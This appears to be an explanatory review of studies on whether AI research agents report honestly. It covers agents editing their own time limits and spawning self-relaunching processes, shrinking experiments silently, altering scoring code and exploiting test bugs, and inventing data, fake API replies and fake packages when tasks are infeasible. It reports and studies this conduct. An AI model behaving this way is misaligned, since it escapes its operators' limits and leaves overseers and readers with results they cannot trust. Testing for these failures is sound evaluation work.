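The case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* are the main evidence on the other side. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs to work on questions from two unpublished papers. The questions were whether adjusting a language model's weights can control its personality traits, and how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate.

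Both agents dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results. The personality agent gave up its planned headline after an early test found no effect. It later compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim. It then tried a new method in a nine-hour test and recorded that it failed. When a replication seemed to reverse the other agent's negative finding, that agent checked the statistics and found an error.

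Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. This surprised them, since most of the collaborators they surveyed had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, and 4 of 11 had expected an agent to misreport or lie about an experiment's success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later attempted the second question in a different harness and also reported a negative finding.

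The instructions may explain part of this good record, because they told the main agents to double-check their subagents' work. The main agents caught all five false reports that Kirgis and colleagues found. The researchers did not run the projects without this instruction, so nobody knows how many false reports would otherwise have reached the papers. Telling agents not to fabricate worked poorly for Chen and colleagues and for Miyai and colleagues. An instruction to check may work better because it gives the agent a specific task, such as comparing a subagent's report with the saved results.

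That order is a less convincing explanation for why the main agents gave up their own claims. They also had money for further experiments, and AI reviewers that demanded stronger tests. They knew experts would judge the papers, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Even these agents overclaimed, but about a negative result. The second agent tried six statistics based on the model's internal workings, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no statistic of this kind would beat them. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had raised the same objection. Nguyen gave the agent's paper 1 out of 6, and the expert who reviewed the personality paper gave that one 2.

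Fei and colleagues also tested Opus 4.8, in Claude Code, and found overclaiming among its ten most common failures. The two studies are compatible because Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented work, while Fei and colleagues' judge also counted exaggeration. That judge would probably have flagged the inference from six failed statistics to a general impossibility.

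## Do agents change the limits set on their experiments?

Some do. A research agent usually works with a time limit, a chosen dataset and a fixed scoring method, and it can often edit the files that set them. In the best-known case, from 2024, The AI Scientist ran out of time on an experiment and tried to extend its time limit.

### The two-hour limit

When Sakana AI announced its AI Scientist system, it described an experiment that took so long it hit the time limit. The system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the program faster. In another run, it added a command that made each copy of the program start another. The technical paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024), adds that someone eventually had to step in to stop the multiplying processes. It also reports attempts to extend the limit "in some cases", so this probably happened more than once.

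Some of the system's developers gave more detail in 2026, in Dharna and colleagues' collection of anecdotes. The limit was two hours, and the edit raised it to four. The developers call such edits "sneaky" and say that the system ran its code in a controlled sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. But the 2024 paper says that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", which fits better with a program that could keep relaunching itself until a person intervened. Neither Sakana AI nor Dharna and colleagues say that the longer run finished or that its results reached a paper.

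The edit shows that the system treated the limit as code it could change, but not that it was seeking more computing power or recognised the limit as a rule. Jimmy Koppel, who looked into the case, offered a simpler explanation, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*. The AI Scientist edits code with a tool called Aider, which sends a language model an error message and a request for a fix. If the error is that the program timed out, a longer limit is an obvious fix. The model's note on the edit openly described it as a response to the timeout, and neither Sakana AI's announcement nor the 2026 account quotes an instruction to leave the limit alone.

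Researchers could test whether the agent misunderstood the limit by telling it that the limit is fixed and why. If it still raised the limit, a misunderstanding would be much less likely. But even a misunderstanding can cause harm, since the developers lose control over what their machines run and for how long.

### A real result for a different question

A time limit matters for safety because it caps the resources an agent can use, but it is also part of the experiment. A training method's accuracy depends on how long it trains, so a result from four hours of training doesn't answer a question about two hours. Suppose an agent compares a new method with a baseline, and the two would score as follows.

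| | After 2 hours | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 73% |
| New method | 69% | 72% |

The new method is one point worse at either limit. If the agent extends the limit for the new method only, it will compare 72% with 70% and report a gain of two points. This is the unfair comparison described earlier, and every number in it matches the logs. If the agent extends the limit for both methods, the comparison is fair, but the paper describes the experiment incorrectly if it still gives the limit as two hours.

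Sakana AI suggested sandboxing as a remedy. An agent can't raise a time limit set outside the files it can edit. But if its experiment would exceed that limit, the agent can speed up the code or report that it ran out of time, or it can shrink the experiment without saying so.

### Shrinking the experiment

In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied agents trying to reproduce well-known machine-learning papers with limited computing power. They describe four substitutions that agents make when an experiment is hard to run. An agent may use a smaller dataset, train for fewer steps, or replace a failed component with a lookup rule or an "oracle", a function that already holds the answer. It may also test a method at a scale too small for its advantage to appear, then conclude that the method doesn't work.

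The ABE-Ralph harness gives the agent a written contract that lists the data, method, baselines, expected results and computing budget. In 30 runs, each on a different paper, 93% executed successfully, but only 13 (43%) were free of the problems the researchers looked for. Some of the other 17 had several of them.

| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished experiment | 16 (53.3%) | The agent never tested a main dataset |
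| Unauthorised change to the setup | 6 (20.0%) | A model trained from scratch because its pretrained version failed to download |
| Method missing or replaced | 5 (16.7%) | The baseline for the main comparison never ran |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 (13.3%) | An image model that needs large-scale pretraining lost to older designs without it |
| Mislabelled results file | 2 (6.7%) | "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

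These categories are broader than the four substitutions, so the rates don't show how often each substitution happened. Of the six unauthorised changes, only two clearly involved less data or training. Of the five runs with a missing or replaced method, only one may have involved a lookup, so lookups appeared in at most one of the 30 runs described. In that run, the agent was reproducing a system that retrieves documents and then generates an answer from them. According to a summary table, the generator failed and the agent replaced it with exact text matching, but according to the detailed account, retrieval failed and the generator answered from memory.

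In one of the clearest cases of misreporting, an agent ran PPO, a trial-and-error training method, on simulated robots, which need continuous control. All nine runs crashed. The agent's report still claimed success at continuous control, based only on CartPole, a pole-balancing task with a few fixed actions to choose from.

ABE-Ralph runs three checks for problems. First, a program compares the results file with the contract. A Claude model then reads the agent's report and judges whether the report supports the original paper's claims. Finally, another program searches the code for the components the method requires. The harness then sorts the failures partly by matching keywords, such as "substituted" for a replaced method and "from scratch" for a changed setup.

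Keyword matching is a poor way to identify silent changes. The phrase "from scratch" can show that an agent skipped pretraining, but not whether the agent disclosed it, so an honest report could get the same label as a misleading one. The sample contract that Yu and colleagues print also allows a "reduced-scale reproduction" with smaller batches and fewer passes through the data. If the other contracts are similar, the agent may have had permission for some of these reductions.

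The sample is also small. Agents made unauthorised changes in 6 of 30 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 37%. These runs used a harness built to prevent such changes, so agents without one may make them more often. Yu and colleagues gave Claude Code the same requirements in its prompt. They report that it frequently took shortcuts to get a program to finish, such as bypassing parts of a network or lowering the image resolution, but they don't give a rate.

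### Disclosed and silent changes

*Into the Unknown* (2026) found agents narrowing their tasks without authorization, but it accepts that such changes can be reasonable in research. Researchers often scale down an experiment for good reasons. Whether a change is acceptable depends on whether it alters the research question and whether the reader can tell it was made.

Yu and colleagues give an example of an agent that runs out of memory while training on 256 × 256 pixel images. It could process fewer images at a time and combine the results before each update to the model, which takes longer but leaves the experiment almost unchanged. Or it could shrink the images to 64 × 64 pixels, which would also let the program run but would remove 15 of every 16 pixels and change the task. ABE-Ralph's rules allow the first fix and forbid the second.

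An experiment can still be informative after an agent has had to change it. In one run, the agent was supposed to test PEGASUS, a model that summarises text, starting from its pretrained version. The download failed, so the agent trained the model from scratch with three passes through 50,000 examples. PEGASUS scored 32% below one rival and 55% below another, although the original paper had found it to be the best. An honest report would say that the download failed and that the run tested only how well an untrained PEGASUS learns from a small dataset. Without this explanation, a reader might wrongly conclude that the original finding doesn't hold up.

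Disclosing a broken limit protects the reader, but it doesn't give the agent permission to break it. Suppose an operator sets a two-hour limit because other people need the machine. An agent that takes four hours and says so in its paper has been honest but has still broken the limit. It should have asked first, or stopped and reported that the experiment needed more time. If the operator does approve a change, such as a smaller dataset, the agent still has to disclose it in the paper, because readers didn't see the approval.

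### Changing how the work is scored

An agent can also change the code that scores its experiment. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) asked agents to improve a score on three machine-learning tasks, without suggesting that they cheat. The agents tried to alter the evaluation code in about 50% of runs, but never read held-out test data during training. When the researchers computed the score with a protected copy of the evaluation code, no attempt succeeded.

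The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents, because the study used two small, old models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The study also counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever the reason.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

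The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simpler example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards those six tasks. Counting cheating as failure is right only if the model would have failed all six without cheating, and counting it as success is right only if it would have solved them all. Discarding the six tasks avoids both assumptions but leaves only four results. When METR discarded the cheating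 runs, it likewise had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR's lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Even the lowest estimate may be too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

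METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate could differ under other wording. To find out what the model can do within the rules, testers would have to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks.

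## Do agents admit that a task cannot be done?

Often they don't. When a data file is empty or a tool is broken, many agents still hand in a finished report, and some invent the missing material without saying so. A direct rule and a clear way to stop can greatly reduce this, but their effect depends on the model and the harness.

Researchers study this by giving agents infeasible tasks, which cannot be completed honestly. For example, an agent might be given a file of machine readings that has column headings but no rows. If it reports from that file that a pump vibrates at 3.5 mm per second, the number must have come from somewhere else, and a checker can see this without knowing anything about pumps. In the audits described earlier, people or models had to compare each paper with its code and logs to find out whether a result was real. The designer of an infeasible task knows in advance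 that no honest result exists, so the checker only has to see whether the agent admitted that the task could not be done.

### Empty files and missing services

Yang and colleagues wrote 33 scenarios for *SciIntegrity-Bench*, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct. They ran each of seven models once on every scenario, 231 runs in total. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.5, GLM-5 and Kimi 2.5. All seven developers have since released newer models.

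The researchers graded the runs themselves, using checklists they had written in advance. A run failed if it involved misconduct, and it was "flawed" if the work was poor but not dishonest. Thirty-six runs (15.6%) failed. The 34.2% in the paper's abstract also includes the flawed runs, so it is not a misconduct rate. Claude failed one scenario, Kimi failed 12, and the others fell in between.

Yang and colleagues say that admitting failure is the only correct response in every scenario, but an agent could complete many of them honestly. For example, one supplies a formula and a column of numbers and asks for the result. No agent failed a scenario about tuning on test data or cherry-picking metrics. That result is encouraging about those two practices, but it doesn't show that the agents would admit that a task cannot be done.

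The scenarios with missing data or missing services are better tests of whether agents admit that a task cannot be done, and agents failed 7 of the 21 runs in each category. In one scenario, the agent had to recommend maintenance from a sensor file that contained only nine column headings. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, invented machines such as PUMP-01, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

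Yang and colleagues gave seven models an empty sensor file, a week of real electricity readings from which to forecast a year, and ocean measurements with many values missing. The paper's detailed tables show that when these tasks were repeated with the original prompt, six models made up data for the sensor file every time and GPT-5.2 never did. No model made up data for the electricity task. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that every model generated synthetic data from an empty file and delivered a substantive report. The main results still count one missing-data failure against GPT-5.2, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ from the repeated runs.

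In one missing-service scenario, the agent had to send interview excerpts to a particular Claude model through Anthropic's API. It had no API key, so no call could succeed. Yang and colleagues report that six of the seven models substituted a mock call for the real one. Qwen wrote a fake reply, with a message number and usage statistics, and presented its analysis as if the call had worked. Only four models failed any scenario in this category, so the annotators evidently did not treat every mock call as misconduct.

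### Ways of covering the gap

Yang and colleagues call the most common pattern "infeasibility concealment", in which the agent lacks something it needs, produces a substitute, and reports the task as complete. The invented sensor readings and the fake API reply both fit this pattern.

In "identification bypass", the agent notices the problem and carries on anyway, as Gemini did with the advertising data described earlier. Kimi did something similar with flame speeds that should have fallen steadily as pressure rose but jumped from 19.5 to 32.5 cm per second at about 82 kPa. Kimi noted the jump, split the data there, and fitted the tidier part almost perfectly (R² = 0.9991). It then gave four physical explanations for "two distinct combustion regimes" without considering a measurement error. An honest agent could have completed this task by fitting the data and flagging the jump, so the case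 is closer to overclaiming.

An agent can also create false evidence for its invented work, which Yang and colleagues call "false audit trail construction". Kimi had to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into instructions for making copper nanoparticles. Where the notebook described a step as "not fully written here", Kimi supplied a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute and a choice of solvent, and attributed them to a "literature correlation". Someone who followed these instructions could get hurt. The fake API reply was also false evidence, because anyone checking for a saved response would find one. Only someone who knew the agent had no API key could be sure the file was false.

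Ordering agents to keep going mainly affected whether they disclosed invented data. The effect was clearest with the empty sensor file. With the orders, agents made up readings in 18 of 21 runs and hid this in 10. Without them, agents made up readings in 16 of 21 runs and hid this in two. With the orders, each of the six models that made up readings disclosed this in some runs but not in others, so a single run is weak evidence of how honest a model is.

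The prompt without those orders probably also put pressure on the agent. The agent had a command for quitting an unsolvable task, but the tool instructions described quitting as a "project failure", and the harness appears to have added these instructions to both prompts. An agent might make up less data if its instructions described admitting that a task cannot be done as a good outcome. Developers could also try to train agents directly to admit this.

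### Other ways to make a task impossible

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler kind of obstacle in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*. They gave 11 models 200 office-like tasks that involved reading, searching for or downloading a document, and then broke a tool or withheld the document. They define "upward deception" as a final report that makes the task look successful when the record of the agent's actions shows that it wasn't, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

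| Obstacle | What the agent failed to disclose | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | That it could not read the file | 62.5% |
| The file is irrelevant or incomplete | That the file does not answer the question | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | That it used the other file | 53.6% |
| The agent has no download tool | That the download failed | 72.0% |
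| The file to download does not exist | That the download failed | 58.4% |

(The paper gives the last average as 60.7%, but its figures for the 11 models average 58.4%.)

Some agents also wrote the missing document themselves and saved it under the requested name without indicating that it was synthetic. On average, this happened in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and nearly half of the tasks where the document did not exist. In several transcripts, the agent gave a specific figure after its own search had returned nothing ("Dose found: None").

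Ordinary formatting instructions made agents hide failures more often. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed form, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, 95% to 72.5% for Kimi, and 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anomalies also helped, but the three models still hid 25% to 50% of failures. A research agent that has to fill in a results table is under similar pressure, because an empty cell looks like an error.

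The judge in this study, GPT-5, was also one of the 11 models tested, none of which is current. The tasks are much shorter than a research project, but similar obstacles occur in research, where datasets disappear and downloads fail.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing coding tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent can then pass only by ignoring the instructions or exploiting the tests. Frontier models often cheated in this way, and stronger models generally cheated more. The measurement is unusually clean because a computer can count the passes without judging any report.

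Few research tasks contain such a direct contradiction. The closest equivalent may be an order to beat a benchmark score that no honest method can reach. An agent that reports success must have used the test answers, changed the scoring or invented the result. A developer setting this task would have to be certain the score was out of reach, which is harder to establish for an open research problem than for a contradictory test.

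In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower kind of false claim, in which a model says it has already run code. They gave language models 436 calculation problems from atmospheric science that had correct answers. In one condition, the model wrote a program, which the harness ran after the model had answered. In the other, the model worked out the answer in prose. The model could not run code while it was writing, so any claim that it had done so was false.

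The researchers searched the responses of eight model configurations for such claims and found 26 candidates. Two experts confirmed ten of them, eight from the climate model ClimateGPT and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. One ClimateGPT response included a session with a grading program that did not exist, which supposedly returned 1,500,000. The program ClimateGPT had written actually returned 0.000005, the right answer. The harness graded the program's real output, so the response passed despite the invented session.

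Ran and colleagues found no cases of frontier models claiming to have run code when they could not. They searched only for certain wording and left out the models' reasoning, so the ten cases they found in other models are a minimum. The same test would not work on most research agents, because they can run code and their claims to have done so may be true. Checking those claims would require the harness's log.

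A milder problem did appear in a frontier model, and it matters more for research. One task required the model to calculate how a plume of pollution spreads, using a particular set of coefficients known as Turner's. GPT-5.5 ran a real calculation and stated that it had used Turner's coefficients, but its code used a different set. Earlier audits found a similar mismatch in papers that described methods their code did not contain.

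### Why an agent that always declines should not score well

If every task in a test is impossible, an agent can get full marks by refusing everything. *MCAIR* (2026), which presents a system for detecting unfaithful reports, addresses this by adding versions of Guo and colleagues' tasks in which the evidence is available. *MCAIR* argues that honest failure reports are not enough, because in normal use the most common honest outcome is a finished task.

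Suppose a tester writes 100 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair ask the same question, but one comes with a full data file and the other with an empty one. Four hypothetical agents attempt all 200 tasks. The first declines every task. The second never declines, gets 90% of the feasible tasks right and makes up data for the rest. The third is like the second but declines half of all tasks at random. The fourth checks the file first, which makes it slightly too cautious with good data.

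| Agent | Feasible tasks done correctly | Infeasible tasks admitted | Average of the two | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Never declines | 90% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Declines at random | 45% | 50% | 47.5% | 22.5% |
| Checks the file | 85% | 80% | 82.5% | 68% |

(The last column assumes that success on one version is independent of success on the other.)

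A test with only infeasible tasks would rank an agent that declines every task above a careful one. Averaging the scores on feasible and infeasible tasks is fairer, but the agent that always declines still gets 50%. If the tester counts only the pairs in which an agent gets both versions right, that agent scores zero, and so does one that never declines. An agent that declines at random still earns some credit, but it declines both kinds of task at the same rate, so the tester should also check whether an agent declines infeasible tasks more often than feasible ones.

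The ranking of the agents also depends on how many tasks are infeasible. In practice perhaps one in twenty is. If the score is the share of tasks handled correctly, the agent that never declines gets 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%, and the careful agent gets 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 80%, or 84.75%. Selection on this score would favour the agent that fabricates. Even a small penalty for made-up results reverses the order. If each one subtracts a fifth of a task from the score, the agent that never declines drops to 84.5% and the careful agent to 84.55%, assuming the careful agent made up results for every infeasible task it did not admit. A larger penalty would be sensible, since a made-up result usually does more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

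*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) asked agents to set up software projects so that the projects' tests passed. Two of the projects needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to get, so the tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or altered the tests. A third project, the control, could be set up normally.

With no special instructions, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each cheated in all 16 runs on the impossible projects. A tool for reporting problems made no difference by itself, because neither model used it. When Matter combined this tool with a written policy that specifically banned replacements for missing packages, Luna stopped cheating and Qwen cheated in 2 of 16 runs.

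Another prompt, adapted from *ImpossibleBench*, reduced Qwen's cheating to 3 of 16 runs. In the other 13, Qwen kept working until it reached the step limit and never reported that the task was impossible. Those 13 runs would look honest in a test that counts only cheating. When Matter added the reporting tool and set runs to end once Qwen filed a report, Qwen reported failure in 15 of 16 runs and reached the step limit in the other.

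Both models set up the feasible project in every run under all these conditions, and neither reported a problem that didn't exist, so the improvement did not come from declining every task. But the feasible project was a different and possibly easier one, which makes it a weaker control than a task that differed only in having the package available.

The remedy did not transfer easily to other harnesses. When Matter added it to Repo2Run, an existing set-up system, as an extra text command, Qwen still cheated in all 16 runs. Qwen stopped only after Matter let it report problems the same way it took other actions, replaced the main prompt, and removed a reminder, repeated after every step, to pass the tests. ImpossibleBench's results also varied with the task. According to Matter's summary, telling GPT-5 to stop and report contradictory tests cut its cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks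 but only from 66% to 54% on larger ones. Letting it ask for human help cut the rate on larger tasks to 9%.

### Where these tests can mislead

A task that looks impossible may have an honest solution. Matter removed components from three established projects, and the agent correctly recovered all three from public sources. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a larger test that tries to make tasks infeasible by hiding a tool they seem to need. By the test's scoring, the best model wrongly carried on with 23.5% of them. But every model was also scored as correctly completing hundreds of these tasks, from 223 for GPT-5.5 to 678 for a small Qwen model. Either the agents found another way to do them or the scoring credited them by mistake. Until the tester knows which, it is unclear whether carrying on was a mistake.

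Making up data is also different from hiding that it was made up, since a reader who knows that readings are simulated can discount the results. Guo and colleagues therefore counted an agent as honest if its answer or the invented file contained any hint that the material was synthetic. When the requested file did not exist, GPT-5 often wrote a substitute but labelled it as such, so it scored 0% for concealment.

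That rule may be too generous for research papers. Yang and colleagues found that agents often mentioned a problem in a limitations section but left their findings and recommendations unchanged. If an agent ranks pumps for repair using invented readings, a note at the end doesn't make the ranking more reliable. Testers could record separately whether the agent made up data, whether it disclosed this, and whether its main conclusion depends on the made-up data.

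An agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which could bias the results in either direction. It might behave better because it expects someone to check, or it might assume that a fake package is harmless in an exercise. One of Matter's agents remarked that a project seemed to be only a test set-up, and Matter then made the projects more realistic. In another run, an agent reasoned that it needed to create a substitute "since this is a test environment". The agent may only have meant a place for testing software, so the transcript doesn't show whether it had recognised the experiment.

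The most serious limit for research is that an empty file is an unusually obvious problem. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) compared failures that a tool reported as errors with failures that the agent had to infer. When the tool reported a timeout or a server error, the agent supplied a value of its own in at most 1.2% of cases. When the tool reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission, the agent did so in 30% to 47% of cases, depending on the prompt. With corrupted values, the range was 16% to 24%.

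Even a clear signal that a task cannot be done doesn't always make agents admit it, though. The broken tools in Guo and colleagues' study returned error messages, and agents still hid most of the failures. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool explicitly refused to return results for unanswerable questions. Three models declined to answer 83.7% of the time on average, up from 24.4% with the ordinary tool. For Anthropic's much newer Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the average rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt worked better for those two, but raised their average only to 17.3%.

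Research agents more often have some data that are too weak to support the conclusion the task calls for. In Yang and colleagues' electricity task, for example, an agent can analyse a week of real readings without inventing anything and still claim far too much about the coming year. Agents in Guo and colleagues' tests were less likely to report an inadequate file than a broken tool. An agent that passes every test that uses an empty file could therefore still report a null result as positive.

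*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out multi-stage analyses, comes closer to this situation. In 12 of its tasks, the agent asks for data and the harness denies one request but grants the rest. The agent can still complete most of the analysis, and the test checks whether it acknowledges the missing part. Researchers could extend this idea by giving copies of an agent the same question with five hundred rows of data, fifty, five or none, and checking whether their conclusions become more cautious as the evidence shrinks.

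## What happened when announced AI discoveries were checked?

Several announced discoveries did not hold up, others are still in dispute, and at least two have survived so far. People who check a discovery don't know the right answer in advance, as the designer of an infeasible task does, so they have to rerun the program, search the older literature or re-examine the measurement. They also have to separate the agent's output from its makers' claims about it, because a company can overclaim about a result that its agent reported correctly.

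| Announcement | What checkers found | Who overclaimed |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI: programs 10 to 100 times faster (2025) | A flawed evaluator | The makers, after the system gamed its test |
| OpenAI staff: GPT-5 solved ten open problems (2025) | Solutions that already existed | The makers |
| A-Lab: 41 new materials (2023) | Misread measurements, according to critics | Both, if the critics are right |
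| Anthropic: a new enzyme system (2026) | Disputed credit | The makers, about the AI's independence |
| OpenAI: a Navier–Stokes proof (2026) | Disputed credit, and a written proof that differs from the checked one | The makers, about what the check covered |
| OpenAI: 722 mathematical manuscripts (2026) | Errors in some, and many not yet checked | The model, in at least three manuscripts |
| An Anthropic mathematician: the Riemann hypothesis (2026) | No fault so far | Neither |

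Disputes attract more attention than quiet confirmations, so these cases cannot show how often AI discoveries fail.

### Faster programs and a flawed test

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. This system uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying matrices on a graphics processor. It tests many versions of each kernel and keeps improving the fast ones. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over the kernels in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*).

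People outside Sakana tried the kernels and could not confirm the figures. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle bug in the code. He added that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with "wildly different results", and that this should have made the company stop and think.

Sakana conceded the problem within days. In a statement copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), the company thanked readers, including one who posts as main_horse, for discovering that the system had found a way to cheat. The system had exploited how the evaluation code used memory, and some kernels had avoided the correctness check altogether.

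Suppose, for example, that a test first computes the right answer for comparison and leaves it in memory. PyTorch takes 2 milliseconds, and a kernel that does the computation takes 1. Another kernel computes nothing and returns whatever is already in that memory. It takes 0.02 milliseconds, passes the test and appears to be 100 times as fast as PyTorch. A search that keeps the fastest passing kernel will choose this one, even if it arose from a bug.

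Sakana blamed the system's tendency to reward hack. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but the company chose the evaluation code and published the speed-ups without noticing that its own two measurements did not match. Clark thought some of the results were impressive, so some kernels may be faster, but the range of speed-ups Sakana announced is not reliable.

Other developers of such tests have since tried to close similar loopholes. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists common forms of reward hacking on the lab's benchmark for generated kernels and describes more robust tests. One form is calling PyTorch's ready-made operations instead of writing a kernel.

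### Ten problems that were only listed as open

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten of them that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on 11 more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

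Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found solutions to the problems in published papers that he had not known about. According to The Decoder, Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

The overclaim came from GPT-5's makers. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, and Sellke's description of it was literally true, though easy to misread. Bloom's label meant only that he knew of no solution, but Weil's post presented the problems as unsolved. Bloom could check the claim quickly because he knew what his label meant, while an outsider would have had to search decades of papers to find the error.

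In the months after the retreat, AI tools still helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by finding forgotten papers. Models also began to combine existing theorems into new solutions. Bloom's site listed 1,217 problems in September 2026, of which 652 were still unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*.

### New materials or familiar ones?

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory that mixes and heats powders to make inorganic materials. Machine learning helps it plan recipes and interpret results. In November 2023 its developers, led by Gerbrand Ceder, reported that it had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

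The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. In a compound with equal amounts of two metals, for example, each metal may have its own fixed places in the crystal (ordered), or the two may share the same places at random (disordered). Both forms have the same chemical formula and most of the same peaks, and the extra peaks that reveal the ordering can be weak. Software that checks for the ordered form may therefore report a good match when the powder is disordered.

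Chemists at Princeton and University College London re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes, or about 27 of the 41, were probably known disordered versions of the predicted compounds. The robots had made real powders and taken real measurements, so this was not fabrication. If the critics are right, the automated analysis misidentified the products and the developers published them as new compounds.

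According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Ceder answered an early version of the criticism with new evidence that the A-Lab had made compounds with the right ingredients. He conceded that a human could analyse the diffraction patterns better, but said the paper aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

His evidence about ingredients does not answer the main objection, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same ingredients. He is more convincing when he argues that a laboratory that can carry out dozens of syntheses in 17 days with little help is an achievement, even if most of its products are already known. But the paper's claim of 41 novel compounds depends on correct identifications, and Leeman and colleagues' challenge to most of those identifications still stands in the published literature.

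### Who found the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its agents had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for enzymes of this type and picked 20 for a closer look.

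One of the agents noticed an unusual arrangement in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sat beside a gene for an unknown protein and a row of short, repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and it presented only the repeats and the extra protein as new. Anthropic does not know what the system does.

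Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had recognised the repeats more than a year earlier but had not published them. Mestre had, however, given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes, and his group had shared with it an unpublished analysis of a 2022 experiment. Anthropic's agents later used data from the same experiment. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, adds that reporters reviewed Mestre's messages and files, which seemed to show that he had used Claude extensively in this research.

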